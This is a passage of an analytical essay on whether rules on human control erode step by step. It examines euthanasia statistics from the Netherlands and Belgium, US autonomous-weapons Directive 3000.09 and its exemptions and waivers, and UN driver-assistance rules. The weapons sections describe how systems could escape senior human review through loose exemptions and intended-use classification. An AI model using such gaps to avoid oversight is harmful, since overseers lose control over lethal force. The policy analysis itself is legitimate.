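Euthanasia tripled while life-ending without a request fell by more than half, which is strong evidence against a continuing slide from the first practice to the second. But there could have been an earlier slide, because court decisions had effectively legalised euthanasia by 1984 and the first national survey was in 1990, so nobody knows the rate of life-ending without a request before legalisation.

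The legal scholar John Keown, whom Lewis quotes, thinks it more plausible that the rate rose after 1984. He argues that a practice allowed under guidelines is harder to police than one the law forbids, and that official approval of some cases can only have weakened doctors' inhibitions. Neil Gorsuch, later a US Supreme Court justice, expected a rise because legalisation lowers the "price" of the practice. Lewis replies that if inhibitions were weakening, the rate should have kept rising through the 1990s, and it did not. This is a good argument against a gradual slide, but the rate could have jumped between 1984 and 1990 and then levelled off. Lewis accepts that the data cannot rule out an early rise, and for the same reason rejects the claim that the flat rate proves there was no slope.

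The category's boundaries are also unclear. In more than half of the 1990 cases, the patient had taken part in some earlier discussion or expressed a wish, and in 65% the doctor used only morphine or a similar drug. Doctors have some choice about how to describe what they did. BioEdge notes that 18.3% of Dutch deaths in 2015 involved continuous deep sedation, which is sometimes appropriate but can also serve as "slow euthanasia" outside the rules. A fall in one category may therefore partly reflect a move to another.

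Comparing countries does not solve the problem, because they probably differed before anyone changed the law, for instance in how readily doctors discuss death with their patients. In surveys from 2001 and 2002, life-ending without a request made up 0.6% of deaths in the Netherlands. The figure was 1.5% in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, where euthanasia was still illegal, and 0.06% in Italy. Some writers have argued from the high rates in places with bans that bans cause the abuse, but Lewis points out that Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom also had bans and had low rates.

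### A before-and-after test in Belgium

Lewis thought Flanders offered the best hope for an answer, because researchers had surveyed doctors there in 1998, four years before Belgium legalised euthanasia, and could repeat the survey afterwards. *Age-based disparities in end-of-life decisions in Belgium* (Chambaere, Rietjens and colleagues, 2012) compares the 1998 results with those of a 2007 survey, which put the same questions to doctors who had signed a sample of death certificates. After adjustment for differences between the two groups of patients, the odds of life-ending without a request were 44% lower in 2007 than in 1998. Among patients aged 80 or over, the group that critics worried about most, it is unclear whether the odds rose or fell, because the data are consistent with anything from a halving to a rise of about half. Only 48% of the doctors responded in 1998 and 58% in 2007.

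Chambaere and colleagues read this as clear evidence against the slope, but that reading depends on the baseline. Lewis reports that the Flemish rate was 3.2% of all deaths in 1998 and 1.5% in the survey of 2001 and 2002, before the law. Combining the 2007 rates for each age group gives roughly 1.8%. So the fall seems to have come before legalisation, and a comparison starting in 2001 would show no fall. It would not show a rise either, because the difference between 1.5% and 1.8% is within the margin of error. The Belgian data therefore give no sign that the law raised the rate, and they are poor evidence that it lowered it.

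Another factor may have been changing medicine in many countries at once. *International changes in end-of-life practices over time*, a 2016 review, found that life-ending without a request became less common between 1990 and 2010 across the places it covered. Most Dutch and Belgian trends ran in the same direction as the overall ones. This would be confounding, in which a third factor affects both the rule and the outcome, or affects the outcome while people attribute the change to the rule. Public attitudes are an obvious candidate, since a public that has grown more tolerant of assisted dying may both legalise it and behave differently afterwards.

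### Which line moved?

People who see a slippery slope in the Netherlands often mean a different line, the one that limits who may ask for euthanasia. Dr Keizer, a Dutch euthanasia doctor quoted in ITI's *The slippery slope is real, says Dutch euthanasia doctor* (2020), says that every time someone drew a line, "it was also pushed back". In his account, euthanasia began with the terminally ill and then reached the chronically ill, people with early dementia, psychiatric patients and people with advanced dementia. It later extended to old people with many minor ailments, and finally to old people who were not seriously ill but felt that their lives were complete. He prefers to call this a gradual erosion of boundaries, because "slippery slope" suggests a headlong fall.

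The survey figures on patients who made no request do not rebut Keizer's argument, because most of the people on his list would be asking for euthanasia themselves. Den Exter (2025), in *Euthanasia Review Report*, supports part of his account, writing that the Dutch act at first aimed at physical suffering and that its scope gradually extended to other kinds. A standard such as unbearable suffering can come to cover new patients without an amendment to the law.

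The answers to the four questions are mixed here. The direction is mostly toward loosening, and Keizer describes no conditions fixed in advance. The baseline is less clear, because disputes about suffering without physical illness are older than the act. *Is Assisted Dying Really a Matter for Medical Regulation?*, a 2025 article that is itself critical of the expansion, discusses a psychiatrist who helped a woman die because she was grieving for her two sons. That case reached the Dutch Supreme Court in 1994, eight years before the act took effect. The cause is also unclear. Keizer lists events in order and describes a change in what doctors are willing to do. Earlier cases may have made later ones easier to accept, but a general change in attitudes would produce the same list.

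Belgium's euthanasia law shows why the baseline has to be established before looking for erosion. The law has covered non-terminal and psychiatric illness since 2002, so allowing a psychiatric case does not go beyond the original law. The number of cases doesn't measure erosion either, because more people can use a permission without it becoming wider. Wels and Hamarat (2025), in *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, count 236 reported cases in 2003 and 3,423 in 2023. They attribute between a quarter and a third of the increase to population changes, mainly ageing, and find that growth slowed after 2015. The Belgian review commission (FCEE) reports 4,486 cases for 2025 in *Publicatie van de euthanasiecijfers in België voor 2025*.

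The choice of years can also affect the conclusion. *Euthanasia for people with psychiatric disorders or dementia in Belgium*, a 2017 study, used data up to 2013 and found that the share of such cases had grown since 2008. Wels and Hamarat, with ten more years of data, describe these cases as stable. Both studies cover only cases that doctors reported, so they provide little evidence about doctors who ignore the rules.

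The latest Dutch euthanasia figures are also mixed. According to NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year* (2026), euthanasia rose to 6% of all deaths in 2025. But *Toelichting euthanasiemeldingen*, a Dutch note on the same figures, shows that cases based on psychiatric illness fell from 219 to 174. One year is too short to establish a reversal, but erosion that only moved in one direction would not produce this drop.

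### The selection problem

Rules that change usually attract more attention than rules that stay the same, which can create the appearance of a slope where there is none. Suppose regulators revise 40 rules twice each, and each revision is as likely to loosen a rule as to tighten it. By chance alone, about ten of the rules will loosen both times. A researcher who studies only those ten will see what looks like a slope in each, even though the first loosening did not cause the second.

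Volokh suggested studying cases where a slippery slope seemed plausible but did not occur, and these are not hard to find. In his 2005 article, he recalls that the Tennessee Supreme Court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, partly because it feared having to accept incest and harems next. American law later accepted interracial marriage without accepting either. Failed warnings like this are easier to forget than those that come true, which get quoted for years.

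Case selection can also hide erosion. When practice drifts, nobody amends the text, so researchers who search for revised rules will miss the drift and may even count the rule as one that held.

Few policies with tiers of human control have a long record, and the best-documented ones tend to be those that somebody revised, so these cases cannot show what share of tiers erode. A single case can still refute the claim that tiers always erode, or that they never do, and it can show a mechanism if the people who took the second step recorded their reasons. Several cases may add less evidence than they seem to, because they may share a cause. If rules for weapons, cars and office software all loosen in the same few years, better AI could explain all three.

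## Did US rules on autonomous weapons loosen between 2012 and 2026?

US weapons policy has a longer written record than most rules on human control. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed a replacement in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. Both signed versions are public, and comparing them shows that the 2023 version loosened some clauses and tightened others. The most important loosening was in the exemptions from senior review.

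### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sorts weapons by who selects the target. Under both this directive and its replacement, an operator selects the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, but the weapon can do a lot else by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, choosing when to fire and homing in. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

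The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop", supervised ones to "on the loop" and fully autonomous ones to "out of the loop". Neither version of the directive uses these phrases. Its standard for all the weapons it covers is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment does not have to mean manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

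Most weapons go through ordinary testing and purchasing procedures. An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions also needs two senior reviews. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design and plans, including whether the weapon will stop or ask an operator for input if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three examine test results, training, controls and a completed legal review.

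The 2023 text exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

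An exempt weapon must still meet the standard of human judgment, pass its tests and comply with the law of war. The directive does not cover some systems at all, including mines, cyber weapons and unarmed platforms.

Neither version bans any weapon. A weapon that seeks out and attacks people without human supervision fits none of the exemptions, but the senior officials may approve it. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

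### The two versions compared

The table compares the two versions. The 2012 column includes a 2017 amendment that only updated titles and references.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of bases and crewed platforms | Supervised weapons exempt for static defence of a base or onboard defence of a platform | Also exempt for networked defence from another place | Looser |
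| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Supervised weapons exempt | Looser |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Four officials, joined by "or" | Looser |
| Legal review under a waiver | A waiver cannot remove it | No such bar, but a general duty of legal review remains | Slightly looser |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start selecting targets | No specific design rule | Slightly looser |
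| Weapons with several modes | No specific rule | An autonomous mode triggers review unless exempt | Tighter |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial | Tighter |
| Use of an exemption | No special record | Officials should document the reason before development and before fielding | Tighter |
| Points that senior reviewers check | 11 | 14 | Tighter |
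| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions | Tighter |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, not a type of target | Tighter |
| Testing | Fewer duties, mostly fixed | More duties, some at the test director's discretion | Mostly tighter |
| Targets under the defence exemption | Any except humans | "Materiel targets" | Reworded |
| Person in control | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person | Reworded |

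Counting the rows would give a misleading answer, because some of these changes affect many more weapons than others.

### Wider exemptions and easier waivers

The 2012 exemption for supervised weapons covered the defence of "manned" bases and platforms against attacks that were "time-critical" or numerous enough to saturate the defence. A warship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles fits this description. In 2023 the department extended the exemption to networked defence, so that a launcher some distance from a base can protect it and one ship's interceptors can protect another ship. The attack must still be time-critical or saturating, the weapon must still protect people, and the operator's role has hardly changed.

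The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is a bigger step. The limits on the older exemption suggest that its drafters accepted it because people's lives were at risk and waiting for approval could get them killed. Neither reason applies well to an unoccupied drone boat. The Department of Defense also left the terms "local defense" and "time-critical" out of the new clause, though it kept both limits for crewed ships. An armed drone boat could therefore select and fire on an approaching vessel without senior review of the weapon, even when its operator had plenty of time to approve the shot. That vessel might have a crew, because a boat with people aboard still counts as materiel.

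An operator must still be able to intervene, the drone boat must be "operationally deployed", and the weapon must be defending it. But "defending" is vague without a limit on distance. If a drone is flying toward an enemy base, an officer might argue that destroying a radar 50 miles ahead defends the drone. The 2012 text did not allow that argument, because it had no exemption for supervised weapons protecting drones.

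Waivers became easier to request. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Under the 2012 text, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request a waiver, and the natural reading of "and" is that all three had to agree. The 2023 text replaces "and" with "or", so a single official may make the request. The deputy secretary must still approve it, and a more recent statute requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

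The 2012 text barred the deputy secretary from waiving legal review. The Department of Defense dropped that sentence in 2023, but the change matters less than it seems because a separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not cover, still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify. A waiver can therefore remove the senior officials' check that a legal review has taken place, but not the duty to conduct one.

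The lost-communications rule is a similar case. In 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform had to be designed not to choose new targets if its radio link failed. The 2023 text has no such rule. A weapon that its makers intend to switch to choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. But unintended target selection, which the 2012 rule also covered, is now left to general requirements on testing and minimising failures.

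### More reasons to hold a review

The 2023 text makes it harder to keep a weapon out of review by describing it as semi-autonomous. Altius drones, for example, can act alone but reportedly wait for an operator's approval. Under the 2012 definitions, a programme manager could cite that intended procedure to put such a drone in the lower tier. The 2023 text requires review of a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless its intended use is exempt. Some weapons could still avoid review because the exemption depends on intended use, and software may be able to do something that no official mode includes.

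Modified weapons also get more attention. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Otherwise a weapon might pass one review and then change into something else through small software updates, as slippery-slope theory warns. Somebody still has to decide when a change is substantial. The Department of Defense requires a comparison with "what was previously approved in the senior review". This is better than comparing each update with the one before it, since no single update might ever look substantial that way.

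The duty to document exemptions also tightened the rules. Before 2023, a team could decide that its weapon was exempt without making a special record of that decision. Now purchasing rules should require one record before formal development and another before fielding. The 2023 glossary defines fielding as making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use, however the military acquires it. Ten experimental drones given to a commander for use in combat therefore count as fielded.

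Senior officials must verify three more points than in 2012. Before development, they must check that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. At both stages, they must also check that any AI in the weapon will comply with the department's ethical principles. One of those principles requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

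The changes to testing are harder to classify because the 2023 text adds duties overall but also gives the director of operational testing more discretion. The new duties are cyber tests, tests of AI, monitoring for changes in the operating environment, and proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. In 2012, any change to a weapon after its initial operational tests required a new round of testing. The 2023 text requires "appropriate" testing after such changes, and the director decides when a weapon in a new operating state needs additional tests.

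The effect of the new duties also depends on whether staff have time to enforce them. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials told congressional auditors that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The 2023 directive makes some of those guidelines part of weapons policy, so the written rules may have tightened more than practice has.

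### A clearer rule may lead to more weapons

The department presented the 2023 revision as modest. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the directive's core was unchanged, and the department updated it because of advances in technology, a new department structure and a different security environment. An official told reporters that the revision was "a clarification, not a major change", according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The revision also created a working group that gathers the information senior officials need and advises teams on whether a weapon requires review. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, said that the group "doesn't change the approval requirements", Breaking Defense reported.

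Horowitz was right that senior officials still make the decision, but he left out the new exemption, under which some weapons no longer need their approval.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the revision was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", even though it might sound like more control. It replaced a vague process with a flow chart, a working group and an office to which teams can send their requests. CSIS found that nobody had tried to get the required signatures by 2022, and that some officers mistakenly believed the policy banned weapons it only restricted. If the revision corrected that belief, the military could end up with more autonomous weapons even though the written test for approving them was stricter.

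It is hard to know whether this happened, because DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the review. Even a rise in approvals would not prove that reviewers had become less strict, because engineers who had wrongly assumed they would be refused might have started to apply.

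Human Rights Watch wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so a better review would not answer its main objection. Its view that some supervised weapons are in effect out of the loop applies directly to the revision, because the department widened the exemptions for supervised weapons. If an operator has two seconds to stop a drone boat from firing, Human Rights Watch would probably count the boat's weapon as fully autonomous, while the directive would exempt it from senior review. A defender of the exemption could answer that the directive still requires an interface the operator can understand and clear ways to shut the weapon off, and that supervision in name only would not meet those requirements. Without senior review, testers would have to enforce them.

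Other critics think the review is too strict. CSIS worried that systems would need a new review after every retraining. The 2023 text partly addresses this by requiring a new review only for substantial changes.

### "Operator", "materiel" and "confidence"

Searching the glossaries for the word "human" would be a poor test of erosion. The 2012 definitions refer to a "human operator" and the 2023 definitions to an "operator", but the change does not allow software to be the operator. The Department of Defense defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and the 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person, so the word "human" was redundant. Its removal seems to have attracted little attention, since the Congressional Research Service still used the older wording when it quoted the directive in March 2026.

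The 2023 change to "materiel targets" also makes little difference. The 2012 exemption allowed supervised defensive weapons to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Under both versions, an exempt weapon may not select a soldier but may select a vehicle with soldiers inside.

The change to the testing standard deserves more suspicion. In 2012, testing had to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, but since 2023 it has had to provide only "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer glossary adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but it is also easier to satisfy. Officials decide what confidence is sufficient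 and what level is acceptable, so a later official could accept much weaker evidence without changing the text.

### The scattered tanks again

The definition of "specific target group", added in 2023, does more to clarify the boundary between tiers. The 2012 text used the phrase without defining it, so an officer could have argued that every enemy tank of one model in a valley formed a specific group, and that a weapon hunting for them was only semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary describes a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of tanks, and explicitly rules out "a general class of targets or a specific type of target", although Just Security treats the exclusion of broad classes only as something the word "particular" could suggest.

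In Just Security's example, a tank formation scatters before the drone swarm can reach it. The tanks are still the ones the commander chose, but they may no longer form a discrete group. Just Security says that searching for them one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

The drones' tier depends largely on what they can recognise. If they can recognise only that something is a tank, and other tanks may be in the area, they are looking for a type of target, which the new definition does not allow in a semi-autonomous weapon. The lower tier is easier to defend if they can tell the selected tanks from any others. It is also easier to defend if the commander has good reason to think that no other tanks are nearby. Both versions of the directive already accept that reasoning for missiles that lock on to a target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if crews use them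 in a way that maximises the likelihood that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

The 2023 text adds a requirement that a weapon complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or get more input from an operator. For example, a commander who meant to hit a formation on a road might not have intended a two-hour search of the surrounding forest. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could authorise a long search of a large area from the start.

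The case also shows a weakness in any tier that depends on intended use. Officials classify the swarm when they develop and field it, and at that point they can reasonably intend it to attack only selected formations. The tanks scatter later, when an officer has little time to check the definitions. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without approval, so the officer is supposed to notice mid-attack that the swarm has changed tiers. The 2023 definition gives that officer a better rule than the 2012 text did, though a few worked examples would help more. Just Security recommends that the next version clarify cases like this.

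### The order for another update

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The purpose was to account for "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and to ensure that the military adopted systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum did not specify which clauses to change.

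Its general policy suggests looser rules, though. In it, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The update has to be consistent with that policy. The policy also requires AI to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested, but the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop could do both. The definition does not require a human to approve anything beforehand, so it is compatible with both the current directive and a looser one.

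Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed revision could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also warned that if an autonomous weapon harmed people in a country that hosts US forces, that country might restrict or revoke access to its bases. He added that an enemy who understood this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked six questions about friendly fire, enemy manipulation, protection of civilians and what the department had told its allies, and requested answers by June 26.

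The department publicly replied to such worries that nothing important would change. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defense official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This misdescribes the directive, which lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. The official may have been describing what the military actually does. If so, the military was being stricter than the directive requires, and the department could abandon that practice without amending the directive.

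The department has had the authority to approve autonomous weapons since 2012. Anyone who believes the official will wrongly think that the original rule required human approval of every attack, and will see the first approval of such a weapon as erosion of that rule.

The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. By early December, there was no public report that the department had issued the update, so outsiders don't know what it contains or whether a draft exists. The department published both earlier versions, but it could have issued this one without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new policy on military AI may stay secret even if a new directive is published.

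Horowitz is fairly calm about the prospect. He told NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. His trust is reasonable, since no commander wants a weapon that attacks friendly troops, but a reliable weapon is not necessarily under human control. It may hit exactly the kind of target its programmers intended every time, even though no operator chose any of the targets.

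### Faster approvals and a drone command

Other decisions in 2026 left the directive unchanged but put pressure on the people who review weapons. In a September memorandum on drone defences, Hegseth told review and approval authorities to treat delays as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A later version required officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). In both versions, Hegseth promised that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

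These memoranda deal with matters such as radio frequencies, safety reviews and permission to connect software to military networks. They do not amend the senior review, and many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from it anyway because they defend bases against equipment. But the memoranda put pressure on cautious officials, because anyone whose request an official delays or refuses must now report that as a risk. If the same practice spread to senior review, officials could approve more weapons even if the policy's text stayed the same. There is also a fair argument for the practice, because drones can kill soldiers while a defence system is awaiting approval, just as faulty weapons can kill them.

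The administration is also building an organisation around uncrewed weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November 30 memorandum scheduled it to begin operating on October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan brings the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star headquarters and tells the armed services to set up career fields for robotics. Its planners want the command to have some of an armed service's powers over purchasing and personnel. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

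If Volokh's account of shifts in power is right, such a command will probably lobby for looser rules, because its budget and its officers' promotions will depend on uncrewed weapons. That is a reason to watch it, but its creation is only weak evidence of a slippery slope so far. Its name is misleading, because many of the drones are remotely piloted and could keep a human in the loop. Its stated mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, and the wars that made drones important would have given the Pentagon a reason to create it whatever the 2012 directive had allowed.

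The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes another source of pressure, an order that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the article, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic came out of the same policy. The phrase matters because the directive requires more than legality. A lawful autonomous weapon can still fail senior review if, for example, its interface is confusing or its tests are inadequate. If legality became the only test, those extra requirements would have no purpose.

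### Was this step-by-step erosion?

The 2012 US rule required a review of autonomous weapons, with exemptions, but not a human in the loop for every attack. The military seems to have been stricter in practice than the rule, so fielding more autonomous weapons would mean less human control than the military exercised in 2012, but not necessarily less than the rule required.

The 2023 revision tightened some rules and loosened others. The rule became stricter for weapons that attack targets on their own initiative, with no crew or drone to defend. Reviewers now have more to check, and they must review a weapon again if it gains an autonomous mode or a major update. The rule became much looser for supervised weapons that protect a drone. Which change matters more depends on how many weapons of each kind the military builds. An army that relies on many armed drones could use the exemption heavily,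 especially if its lawyers read "defending" broadly.

Neither the revision nor the 2026 order was staged authorisation. The 2012 text set no level of accuracy at which supervised weapons could begin defending drones, and the 2023 text does not report that they had reached one. NSPM-11 requires a yearly review but does not specify what evidence would justify loosening or tightening the rule. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated in six months, which is a good argument for frequent review. But frequent review also creates more opportunities for small changes, which people may get used to.

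The best evidence that one step led to another is the 2023 exemption for defending drones. It sits next to the 2012 exemption for defending crewed ships and bases and uses similar words, and it would have been odd to exempt the defence of a drone boat if the defence of a crewed ship still needed senior review. So the older exemption probably made the new one easier to write. It may also have made the new one easier to accept, if people remembered that supervised defensive weapons were exempt but forgot that the reason was to save lives in an emergency. But this is an inference from the wording. The department publicly gave technology, its own structure and the security environment as its reasons, and a growing fleet of drones could explain the new exemption on its own.

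There is even less evidence that the 2023 revision caused the 2026 order. The White House complained that earlier policy was too bureaucratic. It did not argue that the 2023 exemptions had worked well and should go further. A new administration with different views explains the order better than step-by-step erosion does.

The next version of the directive could change this assessment. If it dropped the supervisor requirement from the drone exemption, and the department cited the existing exemption as the reason, that would be two steps in the same direction with a documented link between them. If the department instead cited tests whose results could have counted against the change, it would look more like learning. Congress should eventually find out which reason was given, because the department must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and, as the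 Congressional Research Service notes, explain its reasons.

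## What happened to the line between driver assistance and automated driving?

Road rules offer a broader test than weapons policy because several regulators revised them in public and millions of people use the systems they cover. The main line is between driver assistance, which a human must supervise, and automated driving, which needs no supervision while engaged. Its definition has hardly changed since 2014, but regulators have let drivers do less and less while using driver assistance.

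### The six SAE levels

SAE International published its standard J3016 in 2014. Its six levels differ in how the system and the human divide the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and step in without being asked |
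| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions, and stops safely if it cannot go on | Nothing while it is engaged |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

Most legal consequences depend on the line between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to notice mistakes that the system misses, while a Level 3 system has to detect its own limits and request help in time. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for Level 2 systems, states that the driver remains responsible at Level 2 and that only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage. Only a system at those higher levels can manage every situation its makers could reasonably expect in the conditions it is designed for.

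A level describes what the maker designed a system to do, so testing a car can't determine its level. A car can cross a city without help and still be Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to keep watching. US weapons policy has the same weakness, because a weapon's tier depends partly on its intended use.

Later editions of the standard did not move the line. SAE International's *J3016_201609 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) explained that emergency braking and other momentary interventions do not count as driving automation, because they do not change the driver's role. The April 2021 edition replaced one from June 2018 and kept all six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains that the new edition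 clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. The 2021 edition also gave Levels 1 and 2 the shared name "driver support systems". It was still current in March 2026.

### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, writes vehicle rules that the European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries apply. Its steering rules, Regulation 79, long allowed automatic steering only at about walking or cycling speed, for manoeuvres such as parking. Amendments that took effect in 2017 allowed continuous lane-keeping at higher speeds if the driver held the wheel. A car had to show a warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and sound an alarm after at most 30. It then had to switch the function off within another 30 seconds, so a driver could let go for up to a minute. The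 car did not have to check where the driver was looking.

A further amendment in 2018 added lane changes that the driver had to start deliberately. The regulation also defined more advanced categories, including lane-keeping and lane changes that need no further confirmation from the driver, but the drafters left the requirements for these blank.

Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first UN rule for a Level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version limited the system to 60 km/h, so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. The driver may look away but must stay belted in the seat and able to take over, and the car must check for signs that the driver meets these conditions. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it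 begins an automatic stop.

In June 2022 the World Forum voted to raise the limit to 130 km/h and allow automatic lane changes from January 2023. The driver's duty stayed the same, but a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The decision can't have rested on much experience with customers. Mercedes-Benz had started selling its system, the first that Germany approved, only the month before, and Honda had leased about 100 cars with a similar system in Japan.

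Regulation 171, in force since September 22, 2024, applies to Level 2. UNECE says it fills "an existing regulatory gap" by providing a way to approve assistance systems that go beyond the limits of Regulation 79. It allowed more kinds of assistance on more types of road, but its first version tightened the monitoring of drivers. A car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with hands off, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must also track the driver's gaze and warn the driver after five seconds of looking away. If the driver keeps looking away, the car must escalate the warning within three more seconds and begin an emergency stop no later than 10 seconds after that. In the slowest case this takes 18 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 650 metres.

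The regulation recognises three ways to begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change. The driver can command it, the driver can confirm a proposal, or the system can begin it after giving the driver "sufficient notice to react" (at least three seconds "where possible"). A system that needs confirmation must do nothing if the driver does not respond, so the human is in the loop for that manoeuvre. When the system initiates the manoeuvre, the human is only on the loop. Both kinds of system are Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road.

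The 2024 text contained full requirements for the first two kinds of manoeuvre. The drafters left several paragraphs on system-initiated manoeuvres and hands-off driving marked "reserved". A proposal to fill these gaps is dated December 17, 2024, less than three months after the regulation took effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the proposal as adopted. The amendment let cars on motorways begin manoeuvres by themselves and drive without asking the driver to hold the wheel. The driver still had to watch the road and be ready to steer.

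Carmakers had wanted driver assistance systems to do more for years. A slide presentation by Bocharov (2021) lists the industry's main requests as hands-off systems, system-initiated manoeuvres, "more dynamic control" and more places to operate. The same slide lists driver disengagement among the main causes of road accidents.

In 2026, the Forum's working party on automated vehicles adopted another draft amendment, which extended both permissions and strengthened driver monitoring. Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs record that Norway's representative welcomed the monitoring but had reservations about the rest, which he thought could bring driver assistance "too close" to automated driving. A separate draft from March 2026 would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Britain and Japan asked for a pause while countries gained experience with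 the systems already allowed, according to *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group.

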